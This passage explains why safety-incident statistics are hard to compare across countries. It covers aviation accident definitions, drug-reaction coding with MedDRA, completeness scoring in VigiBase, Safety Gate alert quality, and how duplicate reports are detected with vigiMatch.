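The definition has many exceptions, including injuries from natural causes, injuries to stowaways hiding outside the cabin, damage confined to one engine, and small dents and holes that a bird makes in the nose cone. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, breaks a bone other than a finger, toe or nose, or meets one of four other medical criteria. For its statistics, ICAO attributes a death to the accident if it occurs within thirty days.

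Even such precise rules leave some national differences. A passenger with concussion may stay in hospital for three nights in a country whose doctors are cautious and for one night elsewhere, so the same turbulence may count as an accident in only one of the two countries. "Serious" also means different things in different systems. Any second-degree burn is a serious injury under Annex 13, while the 2019 product guidelines put the second-degree burn from the socket at severity level 1, the lowest.

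A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable. ICAO notes that it differs from an accident "only in the result", as when two airliners pass within a few metres of each other and nobody is hurt. Deciding whether an accident was highly probable takes judgement, and ICAO lists examples as a guide. An ordinary incident is any other event that affects or could affect safe operation.

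What a state must report to ICAO depends on the aircraft's weight. The 2,250 kg limit for accident notifications also applies to serious incidents and to any other incidents that the state will investigate. After investigating an incident, the state must send a data report only if the aircraft weighs more than 5,700 kg. This duty is binding in the current edition, although *Reportable Incidents* describes it as a recommendation. A near collision involving a 4,000 kg propeller aircraft therefore requires a notification to ICAO and an investigation, but not a data report. If the same two aircraft had collided and suffered major damage, the collision would require all three.

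Thresholds also change over time. On 26 November 2026, Annex 13 began to cover remotely piloted aircraft that have an airworthiness certificate or an operator authorised for international flights. Accidents to these drones may now increase a country's total even if its airliners are as safe as before.

IATA defines an accident differently. An event has to meet only one of ICAO's three conditions, but IATA requires it to meet every criterion on its list, including that people have boarded. This difference probably helps explain why IATA counted fewer accidents than ICAO in 2025.

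European law sets a much lower threshold than Annex 13, because the "occurrences" in Regulation 376/2014 include events that would become dangerous only "if not corrected or addressed". Regulation 2015/1018 lists the types of occurrence that people must report, which EASA describes as ranging from near collisions and structural defects to problems with an airport's facilities. People need not report events with no effect on safety, security breaches that other rules cover, or military operations that do not involve civil aviation, but they may do so voluntarily. The first person to decide whether an event must be reported is usually a member of staff who may have made the mistake, so the law also protects people who report.

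### ICAO's validation group

For accidents, ICAO does not leave the judgement entirely to states. Its Occurrence Validation Study Group, which began in 2001 as the Safety Indicators Study Group, prepares the official list of the previous year's accidents and serious incidents. The members are investigators, analysts and data specialists from states and international organisations, with manufacturers and service providers as technical advisers. The group reviews the reports in online meetings in the middle of the year and completes the list at a meeting in February (ICAO, 2023).

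The group has to do this because early reports are often incomplete or provisional. It also looks for accidents and serious incidents that no state has reported and adds them. ICAO then has four weeks to verify each one with the country where it happened. If the cause of an accident is unclear at first, the group may file it under "unknown". It moves the accident to another category once the investigation finds the cause, so a breakdown of accidents by type can change after publication.

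ICAO bases its annual safety report on this list. Its accident count is therefore more reliable than the poor compliance with ADREP duties would suggest, since a state cannot keep an airliner crash out of the statistics by failing to report it. However, the group can only add events that somebody outside the state has noticed, and a near collision may be known only to the crews and a controller. The group also concentrates on commercial air transport, according to ICAO's *Occurrence Validation Study Group (OVSG)*, so it helps little with private flying. A similar group could not repair VigiBase, because nobody has an independent list of drug reactions, such as rashes, to check it against.

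### Closed lists and open definitions

A closed list is simple enough for a tired pilot or a small importer to use. They can check whether an event is on it, and people in Lisbon and Helsinki are likely to reach the same answer. But lawmakers can list only the dangers they have thought of. An open definition covers new dangers as soon as they appear, but each person who applies it has to decide what "could endanger" means, so reporting differs between countries.

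The EU's aviation rules use both a general definition of an occurrence and a list. EASA argues that the definition should be separate from the list so that the rules can adapt to new risks, and that the list is needed to make people's duties clear. The Safety Gate criteria are similar, since the Commission has added a list of presumed serious risks to what began as a general method. Using both seems best, but it makes countries' totals harder to compare, because one country's staff may report little beyond the list while another's report everything that worries them. A simple remedy would be to mark each report as "on the list" or "other", so that analysts could compare countries on the listed events and search the rest for new hazards.

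### One threshold or enough facts to apply several

Thresholds would be comparable if every country adopted the same one. EASA recommends something close to this to countries in the Americas, because common rules spare airlines from conflicting national requirements and make trends across borders more reliable. The European system shows that this is possible among countries that share a legislature and a regulator. Worldwide agreement is harder. For medicines, either the United States would have to stop collecting events that nobody suspects a drug of causing, or the other countries would have to handle many more reports. Countries may also apply the same rule differently, as the socket protector example shows.

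Alternatively, each country could keep its own threshold but record the facts on which thresholds depend. An aviation report would include the aircraft's weight, the injuries, the length of any hospital stay and the damage. A product report would include the scenario and the estimate for each step, and a medicine report would include whether the reporter suspected the drug. Analysts could then apply the same threshold to every country's reports. They could also apply a new definition to old reports, so a rule change would not end a series of figures.

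Analysts can remove reports that fall below a stricter threshold, but they cannot recover events that a country never collected. Two countries can therefore be compared only on events that both thresholds cover, usually the more serious ones. Recording more facts about each event takes time, and a form that is too long may discourage people from reporting at all.

The earlier phone charger example shows how much this method can achieve. Country 1 filed 90 reports of overheating of any kind, while Country 2 filed 24, all involving burns or fires. Suppose that 50 of the 200 overheating incidents in Country 1 also caused a burn or fire, and that people there recognise 80% of these, as people in Country 2 do. They then recognise 40 incidents and report 20 of them, which produces 30 reports at 1.5 reports per reported incident. If the reports record the outcome, analysts can discard the other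 60, which concern milder cases. The gap between the countries is then much smaller, but Country 1 still has more reports than Country 2, even though its chargers are three times as safe. This is because people in Country 1 report a larger share of the incidents they recognise and more often report the same one twice.

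## Shared codes and complete records

Analysts can discard Country 1's milder charger incidents only if both countries describe burns and fires in the same terms and the people who report them record the outcome. A shared taxonomy lets coders in every country sort reports into the same categories, but it cannot recover events that a country's reporting threshold excluded.

Coding still affects comparisons, because the formula holds for one type of incident at a time. If coders in one country file a burning charger under "fire" and those in another file it under "electrical fault", neither country's total changes, but their fire counts are no longer comparable.

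### One reaction at five levels

Drug regulators describe reactions with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Before it existed, most European organisations combined a WHO list of adverse reactions with a general classification of diseases, while the United States and Japan had their own lists. Converting reports from one list to another could delay, lose or distort data, according to the *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) by the MedDRA MSSO, which maintains the dictionary. The International Council for Harmonisation approved the first usable version in 1997.

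MedDRA has five levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* illustrates them with a patient who feels queasy:

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Stays close to the reporter's own words | Queasy |
| Preferred term | Names a single medical concept | Nausea |
| High level term | Groups related concepts | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | Forms a broader group | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
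| System organ class | Forms one of 27 broadest groups | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the dictionary determines the higher-level terms. The lowest level includes synonyms and both British and American spellings, so "diarrhoea" and "diarrhea" lead to the same preferred term.

Suppose two countries each receive 100 reports from patients who felt sick and brought up a little food. Coders in the first country choose nausea for 80 patients and vomiting for 20, while coders in the second choose nausea for 30 and vomiting for 70. The countries seem to differ greatly at the level of preferred terms, but each has 100 reports one level up, under "nausea and vomiting symptoms". The higher level loses detail, so an analyst using it could miss a drug that causes vomiting but not nausea.

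Grouping reports at a higher level of the MedDRA hierarchy does not always bring related cases together. If one doctor reports raised liver function tests and another reports hepatitis, the two reports share no group at any level, because test results belong to a class called "Investigations", whose terms have no links to any other class. Analysts can instead use a Standardised MedDRA Query, a ready-made list of terms for one medical condition that may combine symptoms, diagnoses and test results from several classes.

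Many terms belong to more than one class. Most eyelid problems, for example, come under both eye disorders and skin disorders. Each preferred term has one primary class, so a table of all 27 classes does not count it twice. Having a single primary class can also separate similar cases. The primary class for a sore arm after an injection is "General disorders and administration site conditions" if the coder calls it an injection site reaction, but "Infections and infestations" if the coder calls it an infection.

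MedDRA excludes the patient's age and sex and generally leaves out severity. A code for nausea therefore cannot show whether the case would have met a stricter country's threshold. That information has to be elsewhere in the report.

### WHODrug and E2B

WHODrug is a dictionary of medicines that links brand names to active ingredients, so a British report about Panadol and an American one about Tylenol both count as reports about paracetamol. It covers more than 688,000 products, according to IntuitionLabs' *MedDRA & WHODrug* (2025), a software vendor's guide.

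E2B, the electronic format in which national centres send their reports to Uppsala, has a numbered field for each fact. Panajotovikj and Mestres list some, including D.5 for the patient's sex and E.i.4 for the day the reaction began. In an earlier revision, that date was in field B.2.i.4b. *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports* explains that VigiBase accepts both revisions and an older format called INTDIS. Its staff therefore have to match up the fields before comparing reports.

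### Coding an air accident

ADREP has no ladder like MedDRA's running from a patient's words to an organ system. It divides an event into entities, such as the occurrence itself or an aircraft. Each entity has attributes, and each attribute has a list of permitted values. ICAO publishes lists for, among other things, aircraft damage, injury level, mass group and phase of flight. A coder could record the Boeing 737 that hit a mountainside near Perpignan, ICAO's training example, as follows:

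| Entity | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Occurrence class | Accident |
| Occurrence | Occurrence category | Controlled flight into terrain |
| Occurrence | Injury level | Fatal |
| Aircraft | Mass group | 27,001 to 272,000 kg |
| Aircraft | Damage | Destroyed |
| Event | Phase | En route |

Some of these values are beyond dispute, but the occurrence category can be disputed. "Controlled flight into terrain" means the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. If they had already lost control, the correct category would be "loss of control in flight". Investigators may need months to find out which happened. The phase would also change if the crew had already begun their approach to Perpignan.

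One accident can fall into several categories, for example when an engine fails and the crew then lose control. The category totals may therefore add up to more than the number of accidents, and a state whose coders record only one category per accident will seem to have fewer engine failures than a state whose coders record every category that applies.

A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, develops common definitions for accident and incident reporting. Who manages the taxonomy as a whole is less clear. ICAO says its accident investigation section maintains it, while EASA's *The role of Taxonomies* says detailed management has passed to EASA, which calls it the ECCAIRS taxonomy. ICAO also says an update is under way.

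### What translation can lose

A state can send reports to ICAO in three ways, which differ in who chooses the codes and when. With the free online form, an official reads the national file and picks the ADREP values by hand, leaving the state's own records unchanged. A state that fully adopts ECCAIRS 2 uses the shared codes from the first entry, so its reports need no conversion. A state can also keep its own database and have software translate the contents.

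Translation works well when the national categories are finer than the shared ones. If a state has separate codes for gulls and geese, both can become bird strikes, and the total will be correct. Translation is harder when the national categories are broader. A state might have a single category for "runway events", containing 60 cases in which an aircraft left the runway and 40 in which a vehicle or another aircraft was on it by mistake. ADREP separates these into runway excursions and runway incursions. If the software labels all 100 as excursions, the state will seem to have a serious problem with excursions and no incursions. Labelling them "other" would avoid the false figures but make the reports useless for studying either problem. Someone could still sort them correctly if each report came with its written description and original code.

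Translation tables also need upkeep. The first release of MedDRA included codes that linked its terms to those in older dictionaries. Nobody updated the codes, and MedDRA MSSO eventually removed them, after most organisations had converted their old data.

### Whether trained coders agree

People who share a dictionary may still use it differently. When 26 MedDRA coders completed a set of test cases, only 36% of their answers exactly matched a standard that the researchers had agreed on in consultation with a MedDRA trainer. The other answers left out a term, added one or replaced one with another. Agreement varied from task to task, and the tasks that coders found difficult were not consistently the ones they got wrong. A supervisor who checks only the cases that coders flag as hard would therefore miss many discrepancies.

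The 36% figure makes coding look worse than it probably is, because an answer with three correct terms out of four counts as a failure. It also measures agreement with the standard, and several coders may have departed from the standard in the same way. Some discrepancies, such as "nausea" in place of "vomiting", would disappear if the terms were compared one level up in the coding hierarchy. Missing terms are a bigger problem, because if a coder records a patient's rash but forgets the fever, the fever can't be recovered by moving to a higher level.

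Random coding errors distort comparisons between countries less than consistent coding habits do. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, assigns MedDRA terms to a report before it enters the public database, according to its *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*. If coders at one such office always prefer a certain term, collecting more reports will not average out the difference.

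### When the dictionary changes

A new version of MedDRA appears twice a year. Versions ending in .0 may change the upper levels of the hierarchy, according to HL7, a standards body for health data. Versions ending in .1 change only the two lowest levels, but they can contain many changes. MedDRA MSSO (2022) approved 871 requests for version 25.1. Version 29.0, from March 2026, had 1,042 approved changes, including one new high level term and one merger, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub.

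Even a small revision to MedDRA can create a false trend. Suppose a country receives 100 reports a year under the preferred term "rash", and coders gave 30 of them the same, more specific lowest level term. MedDRA MSSO then promotes that term to a preferred term. The following year the country has 70 reports under "rash", an apparent fall of 30%, although patients are having the same reactions.

The remedy is to store the lowest level term and the dictionary version with every report. Each lowest level term belongs to only one preferred term, so analysts can regroup all the old reports under the new hierarchy and get 70 cases of rash in every year. They cannot do this if the database kept only the preferred term. If the more specific term did not exist when the coder handled the report, someone has to go back to the reporter's own words.

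MedDRA MSSO keeps outdated terms in the dictionary but marks them "non-current", so that old reports remain searchable. One of them, "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea", is grouped under the preferred term "Vomiting", so an old report with this code counts only as a case of vomiting. Coders today would enter three separate terms, so reports of nausea and diarrhoea could rise just because the combined term had gone out of use. Splitting the old term into three would fix this, whereas recoding old reports with the new hierarchy would still count them only as vomiting.

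Software can do part of the work. The tool described in *Clinical Coding module*, a guide for medical researchers, finds entries that use an older version, checks whether each term still exists and is current, and logs every change. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007), updated in March 2026, asks parties that exchange reports to coordinate the date they switch versions.

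The way coders classify events can change without a change in version number. In VigiBase, medication errors and related problems rose from 1.3% of reported events in the Americas before 2015 to 5.0% afterwards, and from 0.4% to 1.8% in Europe. American databases showed similar increases. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect that the rise reflects medication errors becoming a more formal and visible category rather than people making more of them. This is plausible, but their evidence is that the rise occurred across databases and types of reporter, which would also happen if errors had become more common. To settle the question, coders would have to recode a sample of old reports using today's practice.

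### How VigiBase scores completeness

A report can have perfect codes and still be of little use if half the fields are empty. In VigiBase, a measure called vigiGrade shows how much of the information needed to judge a suspected reaction is present. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, set out the method. The score starts at 1 and falls with each missing item:

| Missing item | Penalty (P) |
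|---|---|
| Time from the start of treatment to the reaction | 50% |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, sex, age | 30% each |
| Dose, country, type of reporter, type of report, comments | 10% each |

The penalties multiply:

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

A report that lacks both the time to onset and the patient's age therefore scores 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and a report with none of the ten items scores about 0.07. Imprecise answers carry smaller penalties. If a report covers several drugs or reactions, its score is the average for all combinations of a suspected drug and a reaction. Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8, so it can lack at most two of the 10% items.

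The score measures whether information is present, so a wrong age counts as much as the right one. The time to onset counts even if it makes the drug an unlikely cause. But a doctor's careful description of the timing in the comments doesn't raise the score, because the software reads only the structured fields.

Of the 3.3 million reports that reached VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012, 13% were well documented. The share was 65% for Italy and more than 50% for Tunisia, Spain, Portugal, Croatia and Denmark. Europe supplied 23% of all reports but 66% of the well-documented ones. Only 4% of consumers' reports were well documented, but the share was over 60% in Denmark and Norway. Denmark had an online form for patients that was easy to use and focused on the key facts.

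The E2B format provides a place for every important fact, but it does not ensure that reporters supply them. Only 11% of E2B reports were well documented, compared with 22% of reports in the older and simpler INTDIS format. The difference may be due to who used each format, since the figure was 29% for E2B reports that came through VigiFlow, the WHO programme's own reporting software.

A technical fault can easily look like careless reporting. In 2011, Italy's reports consistently arrived without the patient's outcome, so none would have counted as well documented. After Uppsala pointed this out, the Italian authorities sent all their reports again with the outcomes included, and Italy came first. The United States had a similar problem with ages. E2B requires the code 801 for an age in years, and VigiBase's software treats the word "years" as missing information. When American reports began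 to use an incorrect format for the age unit in 2011, their average score fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Both faults were in transmission, but people who compared national scores at the time would have wrongly blamed doctors.

Completeness scores are also hard to compare between databases. *Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) adapted vigiGrade to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, and applied it to four sets of reports, whose average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. In the three sets compared directly with VigiBase, most reports scored the same or nearly the same in both databases, but 5% to 7% differed by at least 0.3. One reason is that the EudraVigilance data contain no age groups and only exact dates.

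A report might describe an "adult" who started a drug on 10 March and had a reaction at some time in March. If everything else is present, VigiBase applies penalties of 10% for the age and 10% for the timing, so the report scores 0.81, just enough to count as well documented. EudraVigilance counts both items as missing, so the same report scores 0.35. Researchers with only public data cannot calculate a proper score for the databases in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, because the public files omit the time to onset.

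Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase's average score rose slightly, from 0.35 for reports from before 2015 to 0.38 for later ones, excluding COVID-19 vaccines. Bergvall and colleagues had found a higher average, 0.45, for all reports up to January 2012. The two studies cover different periods, and the state of the database or the details of the calculation may also differ, so it would be unwise to combine them into one trend.

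### Completeness and comparability

Comparing countries using only their well-documented reports would introduce a new bias, as South Africa's reports illustrate. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) examined 8,438 reports from 2017 and found that 11.3% were well documented, compared with 28.4% of those describing suspected fatal reactions. Reports of suspected fatal reactions therefore made up almost a third of the well-documented reports but only an eighth of all reports. Doctors probably document deaths more carefully, and a death also makes the outcome known, whereas 63% of all the reports listed it as "unknown".

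Completeness matters most for assessing individual cases. Assessors cannot reliably judge whether a drug caused a reaction without the time to onset, which was missing for more than half of South Africa's combinations of suspected drug and reaction. Missing dates and ages also make it harder to match duplicate reports. A basic disproportionality analysis needs only the drug and the reaction, so incomplete reports can still contribute to it.

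The average score covers only the reports that people sent. A country could raise its average by discouraging brief reports, which would lower its reporting share. Bergvall and colleagues found no sign of such a trade-off among the best performers, which also had high numbers of reports per inhabitant. Those countries contacted doctors or patients when the first report had too little detail. The researchers wondered whether strict deadlines, such as the 15-day limit for company reports, had made reports less complete elsewhere.

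### Missing details in Safety Gate alerts

A product alert needs different information, since inspectors and shops have to find the product. In 2021, Purves and Echikson, in *Combating Unsafe Products*, published grades for 918 Safety Gate alerts from January to August 2020. They left out cars, which have an effective recall system of their own, and notifications "for information", which are incomplete by definition. Each alert could earn 100 points on eight criteria:

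| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Product name | 20 |
| Brand | 20 |
| Model name or number | 10 |
| At least two further details, such as size, colour or serial number | 10 |
| Clear image | 10 |
| Description of the danger | 10 |
| Action required | 10 |
| Recall instructions and contact details | 10 |

Only 14 alerts earned full marks. The average was about 70 (the study gives both 70 and 72.8), and a third of the alerts scored 60 or less. Amazon and Rakuten funded the study, and Echikson was a consultant for Rakuten. Online marketplaces are under pressure to remove dangerous products, so they benefit if official alerts are found to be too vague to act on. The funding is a reason to look closely at the choice of criteria, but it does not make the grades wrong, and anyone can check whether an alert names a brand.

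The figure of 14 is the least informative result, because the criterion for recall information required a working link to the manufacturer's website and only 58 alerts had one. Very few alerts could therefore have received a full score, however well they described the product. It is more worrying that 26% of alerts had no brand name and about a fifth had no model name or number. One alert was for a charger with no brand, product name or barcode, which would be almost impossible to tell apart from dozens of others online.

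Purves and Echikson found no clear difference in quality between countries. Germany, for instance, published one alert about a necklace without a product name, brand or model, and another about earrings with full details and a link to the recall page. This doesn't show that all countries perform equally well. With 918 alerts from about 30 countries, many countries would have had only a few, and the type of product strongly affected the score. Cosmetics averaged 81.2 points, while more than half of the jewellery alerts scored 50 or less. A country that checks mainly cosmetics would score well even if its officials were no more careful than those elsewhere.

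The same effect could make Safety Gate seem to improve over time. Cosmetics have become the largest category since the EU banned BMHCA, and their labels usually give a brand and product name that officials can copy. A repeat of the study using alerts from 2025 would have to compare older and newer alerts within each product category, such as cosmetics or jewellery, to find out whether the General Product Safety Regulation has led authorities to write better alerts.

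## Duplicate reports and the unit of counting

Even complete and well-coded reports give misleading totals if countries count different things. A report is a record someone sends. In medicine, a case is one patient's reaction at a particular time, however many people report it. An event is a single occurrence, which may harm several people. An underlying fault is a defect or mistake that may cause several events.

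Suppose a factory in Country A prints the wrong strength on a batch of sedative vials. A nurse at one hospital prepares doses from the batch for three patients, and a pharmacist at another prepares doses for two. All five receive an overdose. Their doctors send five reports, and the manufacturer, which has heard about four of the patients, sends four more. In Country B, three factories each mislabel a batch, each batch harms one patient, and one doctor reports each case.

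| Unit | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 9 | 3 |
| Cases | 5 | 3 |
| Events | 2 | 3 |
| Underlying faults | 1 | 3 |

Country A has three times as many reports as Country B but a third as many faults. Both counts are valid, because an intensive care unit needs to know about patients while a factory inspector needs to know about faults. The choice of unit matters whenever one fault can cause harm in many places, as it can when many organisations use the same AI system. It also determines k, the number of reports per reported event in the earlier formula. For Country A, k is 1.8 if each patient counts as an event and 4.5 if each preparation error does.

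### Reports and cases in EudraVigilance

EudraVigilance, the database of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), held 31.2 million reports on about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Most of the difference comes from follow-ups, such as a doctor's later note that the patient has recovered. The database links these to the initial report, so the difference does not measure duplication.

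The number of reports per case varies by sender. In 2025, companies sent 1.7 reports per case on medicines already on sale, and national authorities sent 1.2. EudraVigilance received 75% more reports from outside the European Economic Area than from inside it, but only 44% more cases. Comparing the two regions by number of reports therefore partly measures how often senders update their cases.

In VigiBase, a "report" is a single record that combines an original report with any linked follow-ups, as Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. VigiBase's 42.4 million reports are therefore more like EudraVigilance's 17.9 million cases than EudraVigilance's 31.2 million reports.

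### How pooling creates duplicates

Duplicates arise when nobody links two reports of the same case. A patient and a doctor may both report the same rash, or a doctor's follow-up may arrive under a new case number. A journal article about one patient can produce many reports, because every company that sells the drug may find the article and report the case. EMA runs a service that searches the medical literature for companies, partly to prevent this.

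Companies also have to report the same case to authorities in several countries. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues, 2022) found that seven drug companies sent 2.5 million versions of case reports 7.6 million times over about three years, an average of three authorities per version. In one example from the paper, a company writes an initial report and three updates on one patient. Because authorities have different rules about updates, the company sends each version to between one and three authorities, making eight submissions in total.

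These copies do little harm in separate national databases, but they become duplicates if they are pooled without a link between them. They may also no longer match. At the median company, about 30% of recipients had missed at least one version of a case by its sixth version, so one authority may have a record that a patient is in hospital while another has a record that the same patient has died.

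Duplicates can also arise when reports in one regulator's database are submitted to another regulator. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, manually checked 2,297 reports in FAERS, the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found that 82% of the duplicates came from abroad, compared with 37% of the other reports, and that 42% of the duplicates drew on another regulator's records. A company that finds a reaction to its drug in a foreign database may have to report it to the FDA, even if another company already has.

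### How common duplicates are

Janiczak and colleagues classified 901 of the 2,297 reports, or 39%, as duplicates. These formed 237 sets, the largest of which had 21 reports. Keeping one report from each set would remove 664 reports, or 29% of the total, so the duplicate rate depends on whether one counts every report in a set or only the extra ones. Neither percentage applies to FAERS as a whole, because the reports came from 12 safety reviews that the researchers had not picked at random. The share of duplicates ranged from none in one review to 94% in another.

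Older figures for VigiBase are much lower. Only half of the reports from 2000 to 2010 had enough detail to check for duplicates, and about 2.5% of those were duplicates, according to Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. The rate was 15% for Austria and the Czech Republic, 9.2% for Korea, 1.4% for the United Kingdom, 0.8% for Japan and 0.7% for Spain. If these percentages refer to surplus copies, Austria would file about 17% more reports than Spain for the same number of cases. That would be enough to change a close ranking but not to explain a tenfold gap.

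Duplicates also make it unsafe to add databases together. The 11.1 million reports that VigiBase shares with FAERS make up 54.7% of those left in FAERS after Panajotovikj and Mestres removed duplicates, which were about 23% of the total. VigiBase also contains 56.5% of the remaining reports in VAERS, the American vaccine database. Adding the cleaned totals for VigiBase and FAERS would give 59.8 million reports, of which only 48.7 million are distinct. (Overlap between sources can also help researchers estimate how many events are missing from all of them.)

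The true overlap may be larger. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted two reports as the same only if they agreed on every field that both had filled in, allowing one small difference in the reaction, the reason for treatment or the drug's suspected role. Real duplicates often differ more. In the FAERS sample, only 16% of the duplicate sets agreed on all seven items that Janiczak and colleagues compared, and only 29% had the same reaction codes. However, some of the matches could be false, because two sparse reports about different patients may agree on the few fields they contain.

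### Merging reports in aviation

Aviation authorities can deal with much of this duplication before they share a record. Italy's civil aviation authority, ENAC, uses three kinds of record in ECCAIRS 2, according to its *Information Sources*. It keeps the original report as the sender wrote it and makes a copy that staff can correct. Staff then merge all reports of the same event into a single "occurrence", the only kind of record ENAC can share with the European Central Repository.

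If two airliners come too close near Milan, both crews and the air traffic controller may report it, but Italy can merge the reports and send one occurrence. The time, place and aircraft are usually enough to identify the event. Reports of a rash can be harder to match, because there is no equivalent of a flight number and the people reporting it may not know exactly when it began. Even when each authority merges its own reports, two countries could each create an occurrence for the same flight. Each authority also decides which identifying details to remove before sharing, which could make these duplicates harder to find.

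### How record linkage works

Record linkage is a way of judging whether two records describe the same thing when they do not match exactly. Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a program called vigiMatch to do this for VigiBase. HHS, the US health department, describes a similar system that the FDA applies to all past and incoming FAERS reports.

A database of 27 million reports contains over 360 trillion possible pairs, so the program has to start by choosing which ones to examine. VigiMatch considers only pairs that share at least one active substance and have reactions in at least one common MedDRA system organ class. This saves a lot of work but can miss duplicates. For example, if one report lists hepatitis and another lists the same patient's raised liver function tests, VigiMatch may never compare them, because MedDRA puts those reactions in separate classes.

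It then gives each pair credit for the details that match. A match on a rare drug earns more than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated reports are unlikely to mention the same rare drug. Suppose a share p of all reports mention a certain drug. Two unrelated reports both mention it with probability p × p. If the reports describe the same case and contain no errors, the probability is simply p. The match is therefore 1/p times as likely for a duplicate as for an unrelated pair, and the program can use the logarithm of that ratio as a score:

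Credit for a match = log₁₀(p / p²) = log₁₀(1/p)

A drug mentioned in one report in 10 adds 1 point, and a drug mentioned in one in 10,000 adds 4. The actual model also allows for errors and for drugs or reactions that commonly appear together, which would otherwise add points twice for much the same information.

Conflicting details lower a pair's score. The penalty is larger for fields that seldom differ between true duplicates, so a different drug lowers the score more than a different reaction code does. Missing information does not change the score. The program adds up the points and flags the pair if the total exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more of the true duplicates but also flags more pairs of distinct cases.

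### The new version of vigiMatch

Barrett and colleagues tested a new version on VigiBase as it stood in January 2023, using about 27 million drug reports and 1.8 million vaccine reports and excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. The new version has separate models for drugs and vaccines, and it can read dates in the written description of a case. It uses known duplicates and pairs of distinct cases to learn how much weight to give each score, instead of simply adding the scores.

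The researchers trained it on part of a set of 1,817 pairs that Uppsala staff had labelled, together with millions of random pairs that were almost certainly not duplicates. They also tested it on confirmed duplicates from the American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities. These tests measured recall, the share of true duplicates that the program finds. To measure precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, they gave each model random pairs until it had flagged 100, and a doctor examined those.

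| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, depending on the test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

There is no older figure for vaccines because Uppsala had stopped using vigiMatch on them after it produced too many false alarms. The gain in recall for drugs is convincing, since the new version did better on every test set. The gain in precision is less certain, because a difference of 13 pairs in samples of 100 could be partly chance.

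Almost half of the pairs of drug reports that the new version flags are still not duplicates, although many are related in some other way. It would therefore be unwise to delete reports only because it flagged them. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) requires a person to confirm every suspected duplicate, and EMA assessed 202,820 pairs in 2025.

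### Why one global model failed some countries

The older version of vigiMatch calculated its credits from frequencies across all of VigiBase, but a drug that is rare worldwide may be common in one country. For example, antivirals appeared in 42.7% of reports from the WHO's African Region before 2015, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. They link the later decline to the maturing of HIV treatment programmes.

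In this example, two women of the same age in one country each develop a rash after taking the same HIV medicine. The frequencies below are invented, and the cut-off is 5 points.

| Matching detail | Worldwide frequency | Credit | National frequency | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV medicine | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 1 in 5 | 0.7 |
| Rash | 1 in 20 | 1.3 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
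| Age | 1 in 50 | 1.7 | 1 in 50 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 6.3 | | 3.7 |

The program flags the two women as one patient when it uses worldwide frequencies, but not when it uses national ones. The older version added to this error by also raising the score when two reports came from the same country. Rarer matches raised the score more, so pairs from countries with few reports in VigiBase got the largest increase, as if their reports were more likely to be duplicates.

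When both reports come from the same country, the new version ignores the country match and uses national frequencies for drugs and reactions. Barrett and colleagues tried both versions on every pair of reports from each of three unnamed countries. A doctor then checked 15 of the pairs that each version flagged in each country.

| | Larger African country | Smaller African country | European country |
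|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in VigiBase | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Reports left by the older version | 13,363 | 3,503 | 976 |
| Reports left by the new version | 18,756 | 4,243 | 987 |
| True duplicates in 15 pairs, older version | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| True duplicates in 15 pairs, new version | 6 | 13 | 6 |

Samples of 15 are small, but finding no true duplicates among 15 random flagged pairs suggests, by the 3/n rule, that at most about one flagged pair in five was a true duplicate. In the larger African country, the older version flagged 42,933 pairs and the new one flagged 409. The new version did no better than the older one in the European country, where national frequencies were presumably closer to the worldwide ones.

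### Missed duplicates and false matches

A missed duplicate makes a country's total too high, and a false match makes it too low. A clean-up that removes too many reports can therefore push k below one. The older version of vigiMatch would have removed 30% of the larger African country's reports but only 3% of the European country's. This would have lowered the ratio of the African country's reports to the European country's from 19 to 13.7. After clean-up with the new version, the ratio is still 19.

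Duplicates can also distort the search for new hazards. EMA's guideline warns that common statistical methods may flag a possible link between a drug and a reaction from only three reports, so one patient reported three times could be enough. Duplicate reports of the same reaction to other drugs can hide a real excess for the drug in question by making the reaction seem common in general.

False matches are a particular danger in vaccination campaigns. A clinic may vaccinate dozens of infants on the same day, and several may develop a sore arm. Their reports could list the same vaccine, date, age and reaction. Software that merged these reports as duplicates would remove much of the evidence of a bad batch.

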